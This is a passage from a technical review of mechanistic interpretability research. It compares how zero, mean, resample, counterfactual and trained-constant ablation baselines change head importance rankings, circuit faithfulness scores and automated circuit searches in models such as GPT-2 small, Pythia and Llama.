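| Baseline | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Mean | −36.3 ± 5.9 | −55.4 ± 9.4 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

Mean ablation did slightly less damage than zeroing on both mathematics tests, but the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Most of the damage therefore comes from losing what varies in the heads' outputs. Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by only about 6 points.

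This comparison tests the size of the effect for the five heads, which Bair and colleagues selected because zeroing them hurt the model. They did not repeat the search with mean ablation, so the list could be missing a head whose average output matters little but whose variation matters a lot.

The two most important heads would probably still look important with a different baseline. Ablating just those two lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had also identified both heads in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), finding that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

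The rest of the list is less stable, even when the baseline stays the same. Bair and colleagues compared their results with a ranking made by zeroing each head individually. With 100 runs, their method found on average one of that ranking's top two heads, but only two of its top ten. Tripling the number of runs raised these figures only to about 1.3 and 2.7. Both methods used zeros, so the disagreement comes from the search. A study that found different minor heads after changing the baseline would have to rule out this kind of noise before attributing the difference to the baseline.

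Changing the baseline might also greatly change how important some other heads in the same model look. Bair and colleagues found a few "universal" heads in the earliest layers whose removal damaged many skills at once, and excluded them from the skill-specific lists. Zeroing one of these heads lowered coding scores by 47.0 points and general scores by 13.2. The head attends almost entirely to the token that marks the start of the text, which is the same in every prompt, so its output should be nearly constant. Mean ablation would keep most of that output and might do little harm. They did not test this, because they compared baselines only for the mathematics heads.

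Park and colleagues rejected mean ablation for their study of reasoning models because, in preliminary tests, it often did similar damage to different groups of heads. They used zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive alternative. Sharper separation between groups does not necessarily make a baseline more accurate, since the differences under zero ablation may only reflect the groups' average outputs.

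### Backup heads

Redundant components are hard to find under any baseline when removed only one at a time. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found three main name mover heads and eight backups that take over when the main ones are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) zeroed the three main heads together. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups' direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68.

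They then tested how well a ranking separated the eight backups from the other 133 heads. Their measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

One ranking used the effect of ablating each head alone. The other, which they call conditional co-ablation, works as follows:

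1. Ablate a head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the three main name movers, then ablate the same head as well, and measure how much the output changes from its state without the main heads.
3. Subtract the first change from the second, and rank the heads by the result.

A backup matters much more once the main heads are gone, so it gets a high score. A head that matters equally in both conditions gets a score near zero. Gong and colleagues repeated both rankings with four baselines:

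| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each head alone | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Conditional | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The Gaussian baseline here replaces the activation with a random draw that matches its usual mean and spread, instead of adding noise to the original. Mean ablation here averages over all token positions, and resample ablation takes activations from random positions, so both differ slightly from Li and Janson's versions.

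When heads were ablated one at a time, the baseline affected their ranking, and mean ablation identified the backup heads more often than zero ablation did. But removing the main heads first made a bigger difference. The lowest score with the main heads removed first was 0.19 higher than the best score from ablating heads one at a time.

Gong and colleagues prove that single ablation can miss a backup completely. Let q be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone, and let a be the backup's activation, normally 1. Suppose that together they contribute this much to the correct answer:

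q + (1 − q) × a

While the main heads are present, q is 1 and the total stays at 1 whether a is set to zero, its mean or any other number. The backup would therefore look exactly like a head that does nothing. Once q is 0, the total equals a, and ablating the backup removes the whole contribution.

The real backups are not completely dormant, so ablating them alone has a small effect. Small effects are hard to distinguish from those of other heads, so the baseline can change how the heads rank. LayerNorm's rescaling makes the effects harder still to distinguish. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, the conditional score with zeros rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

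These results come from one small model, tested on 96 prompts at a time. Across four sets of prompts, the scores had standard deviations of at most 0.018, so the choice of prompts doesn't explain the difference between zeros and means. The small number of backups is a more serious limitation, because the score can change a lot when a few heads change places in the ranking. For a gradient-based ranking that scored 0.665, the 95 percent interval ran from 0.471 to 0.828.

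The conditional method also requires researchers to already know the main heads. When Gong and colleagues tried other sets of three heads that did similar damage when removed, the average score fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

### Factual recall under three baselines

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared baselines on factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". They divided GPT-2 small into 24 blocks, one attention block and one MLP block per layer, and changed each block's output only at the last token. In a swap, they replaced a block's output with its output from another prompt that the model answered with a similar logit difference. This resembles resample ablation, except that the two prompts are not independent.

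In their main result, the first MLP block was the most important of the 24 under swapping but only ninth under zeroing. In the Yahoo example, swapping in an activation from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the right answer from first place to 95th.

The difference in how damage is measured may explain this change better than the difference in baseline. The swap score averages the squared change in the logit difference. The zero ranking appears to use the average drop, which is the definition Guo and colleagues give in a later test. If zeroing a block raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average drop is 0 but the average squared change is 4.

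Guo and colleagues also scored the baselines on the same squared scale, using 500 pairs of prompts and dividing by twice the variance of the logit difference. The zero scores below follow from the differences that they report, and layers count from 0:

| Block | Swap | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 0 | 0.170 | 0.103 | 0.078 |
| Attention, layer 9 | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.009 |

On this scale, the first MLP block ranks highest under all three baselines, even though its score under swapping is more than double its score under zeroing. As with the two mathematics heads in Llama, a component that scores far above the others stays on top when the baseline changes.

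Zero ablation did less damage than mean ablation here, although Guo and colleagues describe the mean as gentler. This could not happen if the logit difference responded linearly to a block's output, with the same slope on every prompt, because zeroing removes the average as well as the variation, and the two effects would add. The response must therefore be nonlinear or vary between prompts, and a larger displacement does not guarantee more damage.

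How swapping compares with zeroing depends on the task as well as the block, so no fixed conversion between the two baselines would always work. On IOI, zeroing the first MLP block did more damage than swapping it, but swapping the layer 9 attention block did much more damage than zeroing it.

Changing the prompt that supplies the swapped activation can also make the same block look dominant or unremarkable. Guo and colleagues sorted pairs of factual prompts by whether they shared a subject, such as a person, or a relation, such as citizenship. When the prompts shared neither, the first MLP block scored 0.214 and attention in layer 9 scored 0.067. With a shared subject, the scores were 0.172 and 0.014, a twelvefold difference. With a shared relation, the MLP block's score fell to 0.081, close to the attention block's, which stayed near 0.067.

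To test whether the order matters in practice, Guo and colleagues kept only the top two blocks from each ranking and zeroed the other 22 at the last token. Accuracy was 91.2 percent for the intact model, 70.0 percent with the top two blocks from the swap ranking, 57.4 percent with the top two from the zero ranking, and 59.5 percent with random pairs. When they kept eight blocks, the two rankings gave almost the same accuracy, 81.6 and 81.4 percent. The order therefore mattered much more when they kept only two blocks, because one wrong choice then does more damage, than when they kept eight.

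A test like this needs its own baseline for the blocks it removes, and that choice can affect which ranking method performs best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared several methods that score the parts of a model. Some gradient-based methods, which estimate the effect of a change without carrying it out, did well when activations from other prompts replaced the low-scoring parts, but much worse when zeros did. The paper's own method, retrained for zeros, did well in both tests.

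## Does the baseline change how faithful a known circuit looks?

A faithfulness test replaces everything outside the circuit. For the IOI circuit, that means 118 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, so any bias in the baseline enters the network in many places. Miller and colleagues measured how much this matters by keeping published circuits fixed and changing only the test.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues got their score of 87 percent with one particular combination of settings. They ablated nodes, replaced the nodes' outputs with averages over about seven ABC prompts per template, and left each circuit head active only at the token positions where they believed it performed its function.

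Miller and colleagues replaced the averages with activations from individual ABC prompts. They call this resample ablation, but in the terms used here it is counterfactual ablation. The scores were systematically lower than with averages. The difference was statistically significant for node ablation (p = 0.00001) but not for edge ablation.

If the logit difference responded linearly to the inserted values, the two baselines would give the same score on average, because inserting many activations one at a time and averaging the results would be the same as inserting their average. The lower score therefore suggests that later components respond nonlinearly to something in the individual ABC activations, such as particular names, that mostly cancels out in the average.

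The number of prompts in the average matters for a similar reason. The score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged over more ABC prompts. A small set leaves traces of particular names in the inserted value, and a single prompt leaves the most, which probably explains both the lower score from single prompts and the higher scores from larger sets. The published 87 percent used seven prompts per template and would probably have been higher with more.

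Other settings moved the score further. Edge ablation gave substantially higher scores than node ablation, and ignoring the token positions that the circuit specifies gave lower ones. Edge ablation at the specified positions most closely matches Wang and colleagues' circuit, yet its median score was well over 100 percent, meaning that the model separated the two names more strongly with most of its connections replaced than with all of them intact. Either the replaced connections normally reduce the model's preference for the correct name, or the inserted values increase it. Some combinations of settings gave scores below zero. Miller and colleagues argue that such scores would have made the original researchers much less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

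The order of averaging and dividing also affects the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then computed the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Computing a percentage for each prompt and averaging those gave substantially higher scores. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The first method gives 5/5, or 100 percent. The second gives the average of 75 and 200 percent, which is 137.5 percent. If the full model's logit for the right name is only 0.01 higher than for the wrong one, a circuit with a difference of 2 scores 20,000 percent on that prompt. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

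The scores also varied widely between prompts under a single baseline. They were higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence, as in the Mary and John example, than when it came second. Scores for the middle half of prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. An average of 87 percent can therefore include many prompts on which the circuit does much worse than the model and others on which it overshoots. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

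### Replacements that favor a wrong answer

The choice of baseline made a much larger difference for a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays. Each prompt to the model, Pythia 2.8B, contains a fact about Tiger Woods and golf, followed by a line such as "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of". The correct answer is always football, baseball or basketball, and the score is the percentage of prompts on which the model ranks the correct sport above the other two.

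Miller and colleagues tested this circuit with average activations and with activations from a prompt about a player of a different sport, such as Babe Ruth. They also ablated the whole model to see what each baseline does by itself. With averages, the fully ablated model's accuracy was roughly 33 percent, the same as guessing among three sports. With the other player's activations, it was 0 percent. The circuit also scored 0 percent with the other player's activations, but did much better with averages.

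A model with no information about the player would still be right a third of the time, so a score of 0 percent means the model has information that points to a wrong answer. That information comes from the other player's activations. This is the spoofing that Li and Janson describe, and it determines the result here.

A simple calculation shows how the same circuit can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intact model favors football over baseball by 3 units. The circuit contributes 1 unit and the rest of the model contributes 2. If each part's contribution simply adds up, the two tests give:

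| Replacement for the rest of the model | Circuit | Rest | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 1 | 2 | 3 | Football |
| Averages over all sports | 1 | 0 | 1 | Football |
| Activations from a baseball player | 1 | −2 | −1 | Baseball |

More generally, a circuit that supplies a share s of the logit difference recovers s when the other components are replaced with averages, but only s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, when they are replaced with activations that favor the wrong answer just as strongly. Any positive share is enough to get the answer right with averages, but the circuit must supply more than half with the opposing activations. In that case, a circuit with a share of 87 percent would score 74 percent, and one with a share of 40 percent would score −20 percent.

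ABC prompts don't favor either of the original names, which may be why the choice between averages and counterfactual activations mattered less on the IOI task.

The 0 percent score doesn't refute the original study. Miller and colleagues point out that the study was meant to find where the model recalls the sport, not to list every component needed to produce the answer. A circuit can include the site of that recall and still be too weak to outweigh the rest of the model when the rest is processing a different player.

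The third circuit Miller and colleagues tested belongs to a small four-layer attention-only model. It completes the documentation of a Python function by naming the next argument in the function's list. The altered prompts have the same format but different argument names. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges outside the circuit, it named the right argument significantly more often with average activations in their place than with activations from altered prompts. The original researchers had ablated nodes, using activations from another prompt. Miller and colleagues think the original researchers might have trusted their circuit less if they had ablated edges with that kind of activation, and more if they had ablated edges with averages.

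The original researchers specified the token positions at which each part of the circuit operates but did not enforce them in their test. Miller and colleagues found low scores when they enforced them, which suggests that the circuit's components also matter at other positions in the prompt.

### When averages are the harder test

All three of these circuits did better with averages than with activations from altered prompts, at least in some settings. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues found the opposite on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated tokens, then A B C again, and the model should produce D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

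When activations from matched corrupted prompts replaced the removed components, the circuits' average accuracy was 0.42 in the smallest model and between 0.88 and 0.96 in the other four. With activations averaged over corrupted prompts, accuracy ranged from 0.14 to 0.68. With zeros, accuracy in the larger models fell to near chance.

The design of the corrupted prompts probably explains much of this. They changed activations only at the five positions where the opening tokens repeat, so the test left most of the model's processing undisturbed. Replacing activations with averages changed them at other positions as well. Bayat Makou and colleagues had also found the circuits with the matched prompts, so the search had selected edges that worked under that baseline.

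Averages are therefore not always more lenient. A matched prompt is a mild test if it shares nearly everything with the original, but a severe one if it gives strong evidence for a wrong answer.

They mainly asked whether circuits found on rare tokens work differently from circuits found on common ones. With matched prompts as the baseline, the edges specific to one frequency range helped slightly more on that range than on others. The extra gain in accuracy was 0.016 to 0.029 and statistically significant in all five models. With zeros it was at most 0.012, and with averages it wasn't significant in any model. They conclude that the small advantage seems to come from the matched-prompt baseline.

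The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems. With zero ablation, the edges added at most 0.004 to accuracy in the three largest models, which left almost no room to detect a difference. With mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was about 0.05 to 0.07, larger than with matched prompts but too uncertain to be statistically significant.

Bayat Makou and colleagues were more careful on a second task, choosing between "is" and "are". One model showed a significant advantage with matched prompts but not with the other baselines. When they compared the baselines directly, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They warn that a result can be significant under one baseline and not under another even when the difference between the two is not significant. The same warning applies to their copying task.

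The choice between nodes and edges also had the opposite effect from the one it had on IOI. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a core of edges shared by the circuits for all frequency ranges. Accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 when they kept only those edges, and between 0.51 and 0.99 when they also kept every other outgoing edge from the same components. Keeping more of the model usually helps it get the answer right. On IOI, keeping fewer connections raised the score, which is possible because the logit difference, unlike accuracy, has no upper limit.

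### Testing a circuit that is correct by construction

In ordinary models, a low faithfulness score could mean that the circuit is wrong or that the test is too harsh. *InterpBench* (2024) helps separate these explanations with small transformers whose circuits are known in advance. The researchers trained each model to do its task with a chosen set of components, and enforced this by swapping activations between inputs during training.

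Components outside the true circuit had little or no effect on accuracy under mean and resample ablation, but some had significant effects under zero ablation. Zero ablation can therefore make a component look necessary even when the model was built not to need it. The comparison favors resample ablation because training had made the models robust to swapped activations. Mean ablation also gave roughly the right answer, though the models had not been trained for it.

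The scoring rule still affected how faithful a correct circuit looked. In one of these models, the researchers mean-ablated everything outside the true circuit and counted the model's numerical output as unchanged if it stayed within a set tolerance of the original. With a tolerance below 0.1, the circuit reproduced almost none of the outputs. It reproduced 28.9 percent at 0.1, 84.1 percent at 0.25, and 98.9 percent at 0.5.

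In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), a study of models that edit strings of symbols, zero and mean ablation gave similar faithfulness scores for operations that combine two strings but not for operations on a single string. This comparison is less direct because the main circuits were found using mean ablation, and the circuits may have differed between the two tests.

### Removing the circuit instead of the rest

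A researcher can also ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model alone. This knockout tests whether the circuit is necessary, while the usual faithfulness test checks whether it is sufficient. Circuits are usually small, so a knockout replaces far fewer activations, which is a reason to expect the baseline to matter less.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add 1 to every sum, so that it answers 2 + 2 with 5. The researchers ablated the heads they had identified as responsible for the extra 1, separately using zeros, averages over 100 ordinary additions, and replacements specific to each problem. With all three baselines, accuracy on the altered sums fell to 0 percent, and the model gave the ordinary answer 100 percent of the time.

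The choice of baseline can make little difference to an effect this complete. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports a broader test with less extreme effects. The researchers extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Some circuits consisted of heads and MLP blocks, and others of individual MLP neurons. For each prompt, they selected the highest-scoring 10 percent of units, and a task's circuit contained the units selected on at least half of 1,000 prompts.

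They knocked out each circuit with zeros and compared the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size and composition:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

If the model scores 100 percent intact, 80 percent without the random set and 20 percent without the circuit, the necessity is 0.6. They also measured a specificity gap, which is how many more percentage points of accuracy the model loses on a task when that task's own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is.

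They then repeated the tests with averages over altered prompts for the same task. EAP-IG and RelP are two methods that use gradients to estimate which units matter:

| Circuit units and scoring method | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, means | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
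| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The study's main conclusions hold under both baselines. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks matter to their tasks but are hardly specific to them, since removing another task's circuit lowers accuracy almost as much. Neuron circuits are far more specific. Across all pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two baselines correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and for neuron circuits at 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP.

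The random control probably helps, because subtracting it cancels part of the general harm that zeros do by removing average outputs.

The agreement is weaker for individual models. In the two Llama models, the necessity of the RelP neuron circuits fell from 0.48 and 0.49 with zero ablation to 0.39 and 0.36 with mean ablation. In the base Llama model, the specificity gap for EAP-IG neuron circuits rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points. Neuron circuits look specific with either baseline, but the precise figure for one model may depend on which baseline is used. The study didn't compare baselines for keeping the circuit and ablating the rest, so it doesn't contradict the large changes that Miller and colleagues found.

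### The same heads in both tests

Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (*Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, 2026) ran both kinds of test with both baselines. They looked for heads that two Llama 3.2 models use to classify the sentiment of Indonesian text as positive, negative or neutral. They wanted to retrain only those heads for four related languages with little training data: Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese and Minangkabau.

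The final circuits averaged 63 of the 512 heads in the 1-billion-parameter model and 53 of the 672 heads in the 3-billion-parameter model. The comparison groups were equally many randomly chosen heads outside the circuit, heads with relevance scores near zero, and heads whose scores suggested that they worked against the right answer.

The keep-only score is the percentage of the full model's accuracy that remains when only the selected heads are active. The knockout score is the percentage of accuracy lost when those heads are ablated. Averaged over the five languages, the scores were:

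| Model | Selected heads | Keep-only, means | Keep-only, zeros | Knockout, means | Knockout, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Circuit | 89.1 | 56.7 | 37.3 | 34.6 |
| 1B | Random | 62.0 | 54.6 | 13.9 | 19.3 |
| 1B | Near zero | 61.1 | 43.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 1B | Opposing | 59.5 | 47.2 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
| 3B | Circuit | 90.9 | 64.0 | 29.9 | 16.0 |
| 3B | Random | 62.2 | 52.0 | 3.1 | −1.8 |
| 3B | Near zero | 62.1 | 69.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
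| 3B | Opposing | 61.1 | 52.0 | 13.9 | 9.0 |

With mean ablation, the circuit clearly beats the other sets of heads in both the keep-only and knockout tests. With zero ablation, its advantage in the keep-only test nearly disappears in the smaller model. In the larger model, heads chosen for having almost no relevance do better than the circuit on that test. On Buginese, they retain 93 percent of the full model's accuracy, compared with 59 percent for the circuit. But the circuit still has the highest average knockout score in both models.

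Nur'aini and colleagues therefore treat the knockout as the more informative test when using zero ablation. They suggest that irrelevant heads can score well because the model has redundant components, or because zeroing the other heads removes interference.

The number of replaced heads is part of the explanation. In the larger model, a knockout replaces about 53 heads, while a keep-only test replaces about 620. Losing one head's average output may do little harm, but losing the average outputs of 620 heads can leave the remaining heads with inputs unlike anything in training.

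The reported accuracy figures suggest a further problem. A classifier that guesses among three equally common labels is right a third of the time. Before any retraining, the smaller model classified 73.5 percent of Indonesian test examples correctly but only 39 percent of Buginese ones, so guessing would "retain" about 45 percent of its accuracy on Indonesian and 85 percent on Buginese. With mean ablation, the three comparison sets retained 39 to 43 percent on Indonesian and 82 to 88 percent on Buginese, close to guessing in both cases.

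Across the five languages, guessing would give a keep-only score of about 64 percent in the smaller model. This estimate is rough because the accuracies and the ablation scores come from different examples, but all four sets of heads score below it when zeros replace the other heads. Using zeros seems to have largely destroyed the model's ability to classify sentiment whichever heads remained, so the order of the sets under zero ablation means little. The circuit's good score with averages is more informative because it is much higher than guessing would give.

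The circuit also had an advantage in the tests with averages. The search method scores each head by how strongly its deviation from an average supports the correct label. Nur'aini and colleagues then removed heads from the circuit if that improved a combination of the keep-only and knockout scores, both measured with averages on Indonesian. Some of the drop under zeros may therefore come from testing the circuit under conditions for which it wasn't selected.

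The knockout results support the claim that the selected heads matter more than the alternatives, since the circuit ranks first under both baselines. But the measured size of their effect depends on the baseline. In the larger model, the average loss is 29.9 percent with mean ablation and 16.0 percent with zero ablation.

### When the circuit is at fault

A low score can also reflect real gaps in a circuit, which no baseline will fix. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* found that IOI circuits fail to reproduce many of the model's mistakes even with trained constants. It also tried other baselines and changes to the circuit itself. Averages and resampled activations conditioned on the model's errors increased agreement with its mistakes, although the researchers had calibrated these replacements on evaluation examples that the model got right.

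Much of one IOI circuit's failure to reproduce the model's mistakes came from the heads and token positions it left out. The circuit initially matched 14.2 percent of those mistakes. The researchers then added 63 rules, each of which kept a particular head active at a particular token position, and agreement rose to 75.1 percent on the original held-out prompts.

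## Does the baseline change which circuit a search finds, and how large it is?

Finding the heads and connections in a circuit by hand takes a long time, so researchers often use a search algorithm. The algorithm tries replacing parts of the network with a baseline and keeps those whose removal does too much damage. The choice of baseline therefore affects both what the circuit contains and how it scores, whereas in a test of a known circuit it affects only the score.

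Li and Janson define the goal of a search as the set of edges that minimizes

average loss with all other edges ablated + λ × number of edges kept

where λ is a price per edge that the researcher sets. Their full formula also adds a charge that discourages circuits from spreading over many components. An edge is worth its price if ablating it would raise the loss by more than λ.

Suppose λ is 0.01, and ablating a certain edge raises the loss by 0.004 under mean ablation and by 0.03 under zero ablation. The search drops the edge under mean ablation but keeps it under zero ablation. So at the same λ, a baseline that raises the loss more tends to produce a larger circuit.

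Two baselines can agree on which edges matter and still give circuits of different sizes. If zero ablation did exactly three times as much damage as mean ablation at every edge, tripling λ for zero ablation would recover the circuit found with mean ablation. But if an edge matters under one baseline and has no effect under the other, no choice of λ makes the circuits match.

### A model whose circuit is known in advance

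Miller and colleagues found an edge of this kind in a tiny transformer whose weights came from a tool called Tracr instead of from training. Tracr compiled a short program into weights that carry it out exactly, so we can read the correct circuit from the program.

At each position in a string of characters, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x's. It has two layers with one attention head each. The first head and the second MLP block do nothing, which leaves four nodes: the input, the first MLP block, the second head and the output.

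One edge runs directly from the input to the working head, and the head uses only the position of each token from this edge. Information about which characters are x's must reach the head through the MLP block, the only other node that feeds it.

The third token is in third place in every string, whatever the string contains. Replacing the edge's activation with the one from another string therefore still gives the head the correct positions and leaves the output unchanged, so resample ablation excludes the edge from the circuit. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the edge has to be included.

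Miller and colleagues worked out those two cases. The same reasoning extends to averages and trained constants, where the answer depends on whether the researcher uses one value per position or a single value for all of them:

| Value sent along the edge | Positions | Is the edge needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Lost | Yes |
| Activation from another string | Kept | No |
| Separate average for each position | Kept | No |
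| One average or constant for all positions | Lost | Yes |

This edge had already affected the results in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which tested three search algorithms on the same model and on a second compiled model called Reverse. The paper's answer key listed the edges that zero ablation requires, but all three algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it. They failed to recover the full key, which looked like a weakness in the algorithms. Miller and colleagues wrote a new key with the edges that resampling requires, and all three algorithms recovered it perfectly in both models.

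They had also changed two of the algorithms to score edges instead of nodes. Scoring nodes can rank edges wrongly, because an unimportant connection may join two important components. The switch to edges may therefore also have contributed to those two algorithms' improvement over the original results. The third algorithm, ACDC, had worked on edges from the start. No algorithm that relies on resampling could have detected the disputed edge in the proportion model, since resampling it changes nothing.

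Researchers often judge a new search method by how much its circuits overlap with a published one. Miller and colleagues warn that this can mislead if the published circuit was found with a different baseline. The IOI circuit, for instance, was found by replacing components' activations with their averages over ABC prompts, so a search that uses zeros could work correctly and still return a different circuit.

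### What zeros add in a trained model

The same effect appeared in GPT-2 small. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) wanted to reduce the model to a small, fast version that does one task. They worked backwards from the last layer, ablating one head or MLP block at a time, and permanently deleted the component if the KL divergence from the original model's predictions rose by less than a threshold. With mean ablation, they kept the deleted component's average output as a constant term in the sum.

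They tried this on three tasks: IOI; predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym; and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. At the same threshold, the search generally kept more of the model with zero ablation than with mean ablation on all three.

A higher threshold could have offset that difference, so the trade-off between size and accuracy is better evidence. On the acronym task, the researchers could remove up to about 20 percent of the parameters with zero ablation before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they removed 33 percent and the model still got every validation prompt right. That model kept only two of its 144 heads and all its MLP blocks, which hold about two thirds of the counted parameters. When they let the search remove MLP blocks too, a model with three heads and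 six MLP blocks was 66 percent smaller and 83.6 percent accurate.

García-Carrasco and colleagues explain the extra components as support for the circuit. In the acronym task, the hand-found circuit uses information about position that heads outside it pass along. All the prompts share one template, so mean ablation preserves this information while zero ablation removes it, much as in the compiled model. When the search used zero ablation, the heads it kept also generally matched the hand-found ones less well.

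Mean ablation, by contrast, can drop heads that the hand analysis counted as important, because an average is a good substitute for any head whose output hardly varies within the template. On IOI, where the study used a single template, the search with means kept only 57 percent of the hand-found heads when it left the MLP blocks intact, yet the reduced model was 100 percent accurate. This may be partly because some hand-found heads contribute very little.

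Accuracy is also a weak check on some tasks. On Greater-Than, a model that always answers "99" is right every time. When the search used zeros and included MLP blocks, accuracy jumped to 100 percent once about half the model had been removed, and García-Carrasco and colleagues suspect that the damaged model was always answering "99". The KL divergence would detect this, because the original model spreads its probability over many later years.

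### Searching with trained constants

Li and Janson searched for circuits on IOI and Greater-Than with optimal, counterfactual, mean and resample ablation, and scored every circuit by KL divergence. For Greater-Than, the counterfactual prompt changes the first year to one ending in "01", so that all numerical completions are about equally valid.

A search like ACDC, which ablates edges one at a time and drops those whose effect is below a threshold, would have to retrain the optimal ablation constants for every candidate circuit. Li and Janson therefore devised uniform gradient sampling, which adjusts the edges and the constants together.

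Each edge has a probability of belonging to the circuit. In any one run, some edges carry their real activation, some carry the replacement, and some carry a blend:

α × real activation + (1 − α) × replacement

where α is a random number between 0 and 1. The slope of the loss with respect to α, averaged over that whole range, equals the loss at α = 1 minus the loss at α = 0. That difference is the effect of restoring the edge. The algorithm estimates it for many edges at once, which is an approximation because the blended edges can interfere with one another. It then raises or lowers each edge's probability. Most of the probabilities end up close to 0 or 1, and the final circuit contains the edges above 0.5.

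The search algorithm alone makes a large difference. With counterfactual ablation on IOI, uniform gradient sampling found a circuit of 385 edges with a divergence of 0.220, while the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable divergence had about twice as many edges. Comparing baselines fairly requires keeping the algorithm the same, so the figures below all come from uniform gradient sampling.

At 1,000 edges, about 3 percent of the 32,491 in GPT-2 small, the best IOI circuit under optimal ablation had 32 percent lower loss than the best under counterfactual ablation. It had 62 percent lower loss than the best under mean ablation and 88 percent lower than under resample ablation. The improvement was larger still for smaller circuits. The first column of figures restates these results as multiples of the optimal loss, and the other two give the divergences of smaller circuits from the test that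 Li and Janson ran against random ones:

| Baseline | IOI, 1,000 edges (optimal = 1) | IOI, 400–500 edges | Greater-Than, 200–300 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 | 0.176 | 0.029 |
| Counterfactual | 1.5 | 0.191 | 0.021 |
| Mean | 2.6 | 0.264 | 0.033 |
| Resample | 8.3 | 1.779 | 0.056 |

Part of this was bound to happen. If optimal ablation's constants can take any values that the other total ablations insert, it does at least as well as they do on any given circuit, so its best circuit does at least as well as theirs. Only the size of the gap would then be informative.

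Li and Janson restricted the constants more than the means. The means differed from one token position to the next, but each component had one constant for all positions after the first. As the compiled model shows, a single constant can't convey position, so a circuit may need extra edges to supply it. The constants still gave much lower losses than the means despite this restriction, so the guarantee doesn't explain the result. The guarantee also didn't cover the comparison with counterfactual ablation, which isn't a total ablation.

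The large gap for resampling is due more to the IOI prompts than to resampling in general. The prompts come from several templates, so a replacement activation usually comes from a different word in a different sentence structure. Greater-Than has only one template, and the divergence under resampling was 0.056 there, compared with 1.779 on IOI. The two columns are not strictly comparable, since the tasks and circuit sizes differ, but under the other three baselines the divergence differs between the tasks by far less than thirtyfold.

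Counterfactual ablation also does better than optimal ablation in the Greater-Than column. These figures come from the shortened training that Li and Janson used for the random-circuit test. In their main comparison, with full training, optimal ablation gave by far the lowest loss on this task too. A circuit's score under optimal ablation therefore depends on how long the researcher trains.

These results mean that a search with trained constants needs fewer edges to reach any given loss. They don't show how much the circuits found with different baselines overlap, because two circuits of 1,000 edges can have similar losses and share only some of their edges.

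### Hand-found circuits against the best of their size

Li and Janson also compared the circuits from their search with those that earlier researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-found one had 29 percent lower loss on IOI and 42 percent lower on Greater-Than. Under the other three baselines, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-found ones had 84 to 85 percent lower loss on IOI and 70 to 84 percent lower on Greater-Than.

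| Baseline | Hand-found loss ÷ searched loss, IOI | Hand-found loss ÷ searched loss, Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Mean, resample and counterfactual | 6.3 to 6.7 | 3.3 to 6.3 |

Li and Janson infer that optimal ablation is the better way to evaluate circuits. The hand-found circuits are based on a detailed understanding of the mechanism, so they arguably contain the important components and should score close to the best possible. They do so only under optimal ablation. On this view, the other baselines inflate the loss because they give the ablated components misleading values.

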